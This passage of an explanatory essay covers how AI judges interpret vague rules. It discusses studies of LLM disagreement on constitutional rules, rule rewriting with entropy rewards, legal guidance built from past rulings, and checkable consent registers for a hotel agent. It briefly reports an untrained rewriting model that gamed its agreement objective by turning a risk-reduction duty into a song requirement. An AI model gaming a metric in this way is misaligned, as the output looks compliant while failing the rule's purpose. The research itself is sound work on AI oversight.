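| minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonization) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
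| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three instructions) |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule. "Negative implication" worked best for two rules and worst for another. "Surplus meaning" had the lowest average disagreement across the five rules, about 0.52 compared with 0.67 for no instruction.

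The instructions may not account for all of the improvement. The prompts that contained these instructions also told the model that many rules have ambiguities a judge must resolve, and the baseline prompt did not. A baseline with that statement but no method of interpretation would have shown how much the method adds.

An instruction of this kind adds only a few sentences to each prompt. The incitement tree from the Rulemapping test already attaches similar guidance to each condition. For Anna's form, the hotel could tell the model that agreement covers only recipients the form names. The model would then probably mark consent to the travel insurer as absent every time. But that consistency would come from the hotel's choice of the narrow interpretation, which someone has to make and defend.

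### From "oppose" to "do not promote"

For the revision experiment, He and colleagues used one model, Qwen2.5-32B, under all 12 instructions as a panel of 12 interpreters. A smaller model rewrote the rules. In one version it received examples that had divided the panel, proposed ten revisions per round, and kept the one with the lowest entropy. In another, the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward:

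0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

The edit distance measures how many characters changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that second term, nothing would push the model to stay close to the original.

The best revisions reduced entropy sharply on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model had not used.

| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
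| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
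| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 dissented in every conversation, the average entropy would be 0.413. An average of 0.033 would correspond to one dissenter in only about 8% of conversations and none in the rest.

The first three revisions replace a duty to do something, such as oppose torture, with a duty to avoid something, such as promoting it. A classifier no longer has to decide whether torture is relevant to a pancake recipe, because the recipe clearly doesn't promote it. But the change also removes the duty to speak up, so a chatbot helping with an essay that praises a cruel regime might have had to object under the original rule but could perhaps stay silent under the new one.

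Seven people checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the rules' meaning. For one of the trained rewriting models, most of them saw no substantial change in any of the five rules. The untrained model failed this check on four of the five. It turned the duty to minimize long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include at least one "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which may have been easy to judge but did not serve the original rule's purpose.

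### Does more agreement mean more correct answers?

Like kappa, entropy cannot show whether the judges are right, because it stays the same if every "yes" and "no" is swapped. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

Two groups of judges can also each become more consistent while disagreeing more with each other. For the rule about assumptions, the narrow instruction reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.47 and the broad one to 0.40, but the two instructions sometimes lead the same model to opposite verdicts. If the hotel adopts one and the booking platform adopts the other, each company's panel may agree more than before, and the companies may still suspend each other.

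Another weakness of the revision results is that all 12 interpreters were the same model. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule, with an entropy of 0.81. But when Qwen2.5 alone judged it under different instructions, the rule's entropy never rose above 0.029, the lowest of all 56 rules. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought were among the most divisive for Qwen2.5 under different instructions, but among the least divisive between models. So a revision that makes one model consistent may do little to make two agents agree if they run on different models.

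More agreement still has some value. If two judges disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so persistent disagreement limits how accurate the group can be. When a question has no settled answer, consistency at least means that two guests who signed the same form get the same treatment. But the hotel has to test correctness separately, for instance by having a lawyer write down the intended answers to 50 cases before anyone revises the rule.

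More precise wording might also make political agreement harder, since vagueness is often said to help people with different aims agree on a text. Dong and colleagues tested this on four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found no consistent tendency for more ambiguous proposals to win broader support. The proposals were statements in online discussions, however, so negotiators drafting a treaty might still need some vagueness.

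### What courts have already called a dwelling

A hotel can keep the rule as written and give the model examples of how others have applied it. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 vague terms from Chinese law, including "dwelling". Theft from a dwelling usually carries a heavier punishment than ordinary theft.

Their program finds published judgments that cite the relevant article and use the term in the court's reasoning. A language model discards judgments that only mention the term, then extracts the court's reason for applying or not applying it in each remaining judgment. Courts had applied the terms more than ten times as often as they had rejected them, so the program balances the two groups by sampling. A model then turns the reasons into a guidance note that explains the term, gives examples of where it does and does not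 apply, and lists considerations for borderline cases.

To test a note, the researchers gave a model the facts of a new case and asked it whether the term applied. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B. Macro-F1 is an average that gives each term equal weight.

| Guidance for the model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| China's official judicial interpretations | 72.1% | 66.5% |
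| Notes by legal professionals | 72.1% | 65.3% |
| Notes by a model without past cases | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Notes by a model from past cases | 75.0% | 70.9% |

The term applied in about two-thirds of the test cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 67% of the time, and even 75% is modest by comparison. Of the 9.5-point gain in macro-F1, 5.8 points came from a note that the model could write without looking at any cases. The other 3.7 points came from past rulings. That part of the gain seems to depend on concrete examples, since macro-F1 fell to 67.4% when the researchers deleted the example cases from the notes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may start from a higher score.

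One theft case shows how past rulings can add to the ordinary meaning of "dwelling". A man stole from the home of a woman he had visited to pay for sex. Without guidance, the model called the home a dwelling because it was a private living space. The court had held that it was not a dwelling, because it served as a place of business and not for family life. With a note based on past rulings, the model reached the court's answer. A dictionary definition would probably not have led it there.

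Two legal experts rated the machine-written notes from past cases slightly less accurate than notes by legal professionals (7.2 out of 10 compared with 7.7), but more comprehensive (7.2 compared with 6.1). A lawyer could therefore correct a draft of this kind instead of starting from scratch.

This method needs many rulings. Luo and colleagues wrote the notes from about 165 relevant cases per term, and they chose terms that courts often discuss. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that better retrieval cannot solve the problem of general clauses such as "reasonable" or "fair", because no reference material covers every context and nobody can break these terms into well-defined factors. The Chinese results don't refute this, since "dwelling" is much narrower than "fair". Earlier judgments did not clearly improve the verdicts in the Dutch insolvency test.

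Probably no court has ever ruled on "partners who help us improve your stay", so the hotel would have little to retrieve at first. Over time, it could build up its own appeal rulings. These would help with forms that resemble Anna's, but no ruling can show that a particular guest phoned to withdraw.

### Rules written for the logs

An organization can write rules with conditions it can check against its existing records, rather than helping the model interpret the conditions. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that drafts such rules. In the paper's example, a restaurant wants a rule about staff attendance. A language model can write a fluent policy, but enforcing it may require information from tracking systems or staff testimony that the restaurant doesn't record.

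Their program plans the rule before writing it. It fills in five parts: whom the rule covers and where, what triggers it, what it requires, which record shows compliance, and how someone checks that record. It then tries 200 changes to these parts, mostly keeping those that improve a score. The score includes a penalty for any plan that the available records cannot support. The program then turns the plan into prose.

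On 88 test goals, the average quality of the rules, as graded by GPT-5.1, rose from 68.8% with direct prompting to 81.0% with the full program. In an automatic check, 51.1% of the program's plans could run on the available records, compared with none from direct prompting. A version without suggestions from a language model passed this check 77.3% of the time, but its rules scored only 67.2% for quality. In a separate audit of 48 tasks, three people judged 75.0% of the full program's rules to be executable.

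The program can only use records that exist, and it needs an accurate description of them. When the researchers described the organization's roles and records incorrectly, quality fell by 9.7 points. Trying to write a checkable rule about withdrawn consent could still be useful to the hotel, because anyone who tried would soon notice that the front desk doesn't log what guests say there.

### The hotel's rule, rewritten

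The hotel needs two new systems to replace all three judgments with records. A *consent register* stores, for each permission, the guest, the type of data, the recipient, the date, and the wording the guest saw. *Labels at the source* mark information as personal when it enters the booking system, so Anna's telephone number is stored with the label "guest data: Anna Berg".

Labels are useful only if they follow the data. Provenance tracking records where each piece of information came from and passes its labels on to every copy. This is straightforward when a program copies a number between fields, but harder when a language model summarizes a guest file, because the program cannot determine which words in the summary depend on the file. The cautious solution is to apply the file's labels to the whole summary.

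The hotel can now write:

> The agent must not send *d* to *r*
> if *d* carries a guest-data label for a person *p*,
> and *r* is neither an address on *p*'s booking nor one of the hotel's own addresses,
> and the register has no current entry in which *p* names *r* and permits sending it this type of data.

In symbols:

Label(*d*, *p*) ∧ ¬KnownAddress(*r*, *p*) ∧ ¬Entry(*p*, *d*, *r*) → Forbidden(send(*d*, *r*))

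A program can check every condition without a language model. Anna agreed to sharing with unnamed "partners", and her agreement does not name the travel insurer, so the register has no entry for the insurer. The agent therefore must not send the insurer her number, and nobody has to decide what "partners" means.

But the new conditions are not the same as the old ones, and they differ in both directions.

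| Situation | What the new rule does | What the old rule required |
|---|---|---|
| A receptionist refused to give a guest the wifi password until he ticked "yes" | Permits sending | Forbid it, if his consent was not free |
| A guest withdrew by telephone and nobody updated the register | Permits sending | Forbid it |
| An employee types an unlabelled remark about "the woman in room 12" into a message to a supplier who has the room list | Permits sending | Forbid it without her consent |
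| A guest asks the concierge aloud to give her number to a tour company | Forbids sending | Not forbid it |
| A summary of guest files says only that 41 guests came from Sweden | Forbids sending, because the summary inherited its labels | Not forbid it, if nobody can identify a guest from it |

Suppose the agent considers 1,000 disclosures of labelled guest data to third parties. In 600 cases the guest has validly consented, and the register records 540 of those permissions. In the other 400 there is no valid consent, but the register has an entry for 12 of them because the guest was pressured into consenting or a withdrawal was not recorded. The agent makes 552 disclosures, of which 12 are violations, and blocks 448, of which 60 would have been lawful. Its recall in blocking violations is 388/400, or 97%, and its precision is 388/448, or about 87%.

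Those would be good results for a classifier, but the hotel might never see them. If it tests the program against the register, the program will be right in all 1,000 cases. The errors occur when an entry doesn't match whether consent was given, just as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island didn't match the valve's actual position.

### Which way should a record err?

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to replace an ideal norm with the closest one that can be checked from the available observations. In its example, the speed limit is 60 miles per hour, but the camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The best substitute forbids driving faster than 70. It never flags drivers who obey the limit, but it misses those who exceed 60 without exceeding 70.

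The method looks for two approximations of a condition *φ*. The inner one, *φ*⁻, is true only where the observations guarantee *φ*, and the outer one, *φ*⁺, is true wherever they leave *φ* possible:

*φ*⁻ → *φ* → *φ*⁺

Alechina and colleagues use the inner approximation for the act that a norm prohibits, so that nobody is punished unfairly. They prove that the resulting norm detects at least as many real violations as any other checkable norm that produces no false accusations. The time needed to find it can grow exponentially with the size of the norm, though this hardly matters for a rule with three conditions.

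To apply the method to the consent register, let *φ* be "the agent sends a guest's data to a third party without valid consent". Even a recorded refusal does not guarantee *φ*, because the guest may have changed her mind and told the concierge. The inner approximation is therefore empty, and a norm built on it would forbid nothing. The outer approximation is safer for an agent that must prevent leaks, but it forbids every disclosure to a third party, because any recorded consent might have been given under pressure. The hotel's new rule lies between these extremes, so it allows some disclosures without valid consent and forbids some with it.

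The hotel can remove one kind of mismatch between its register and actual consent by announcing that it will share data only on the basis of a register entry. It may do this because the data-sharing rule never obliged it to send anything. The guest who spoke to the concierge then has to fill in a form, which is a nuisance but not a breach of her rights. But the hotel cannot declare that a tick made under pressure is valid consent, or that a withdrawal by telephone doesn't count, because the GDPR determines both.

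To reduce the remaining mistakes, the hotel has to change how its staff work. Receptionists could enter withdrawals on the check-in screen, and guests could give their permission on their own phones after they already have the wifi password, neither of which requires a better model.

Sometimes a program can also infer unrecorded facts without any change to the norm. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) reconstructs agents' unobserved actions from the ones a monitor has seen, which lets it detect more violations. In its simulations, full reconstruction performed on average 15% better than an approximate version that needs less computation. If a marketing firm writes to thank the hotel for its guest list, the hotel can infer that somebody sent one, even if the log is empty. A private conversation at the front desk usually leaves no evidence from which the hotel could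 infer what was said.

### Matching the remedy to the gap

The remedies address different sources of the grounding gap, so the hotel should find out which source causes most of its errors before choosing a remedy.

| Remedy | Classification error | Missing fact | Indeterminacy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the wording | Reduces it if the new terms are easier to recognize | No effect | Settles the disputes the drafter foresaw | The rule may change its meaning |
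| Fix how to read the rule | Uncertain | No effect | Settles some disputes by choosing a side | Someone must justify the choice |
| Supply past rulings | Reduces it modestly | No effect | Helps where someone has ruled on similar facts | Needs many decided cases |
| Use registers and labels | Almost removes it for the recorded fact | Reduces it if staff record every change | Replaces the disputed term with a recorded one | Wrong permissions and prohibitions |
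| Reconstruct events from traces | No effect | Reduces it where traces exist | No effect | Some inferences will be wrong |

Missing facts are the largest problem in classifying consent, so a register of consent will probably help more than redefining the word. The register must also record withdrawals, or the agent will keep applying outdated permissions. For pseudonymised data, the hotel could record which recipients hold a list of guest numbers, since the agent cannot tell this from the text of a message.

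Harm is the hardest of the three to replace, because a consequence can't be recorded before it happens. A ban on telling outsiders whether a named person is staying at the hotel is easy to check, but it would also keep the agent from helping the colleague who has Anna's laptop charger. The agent could instead offer to pass a message to any guest of that name, without confirming that there is one, and let Anna decide whether to respond.
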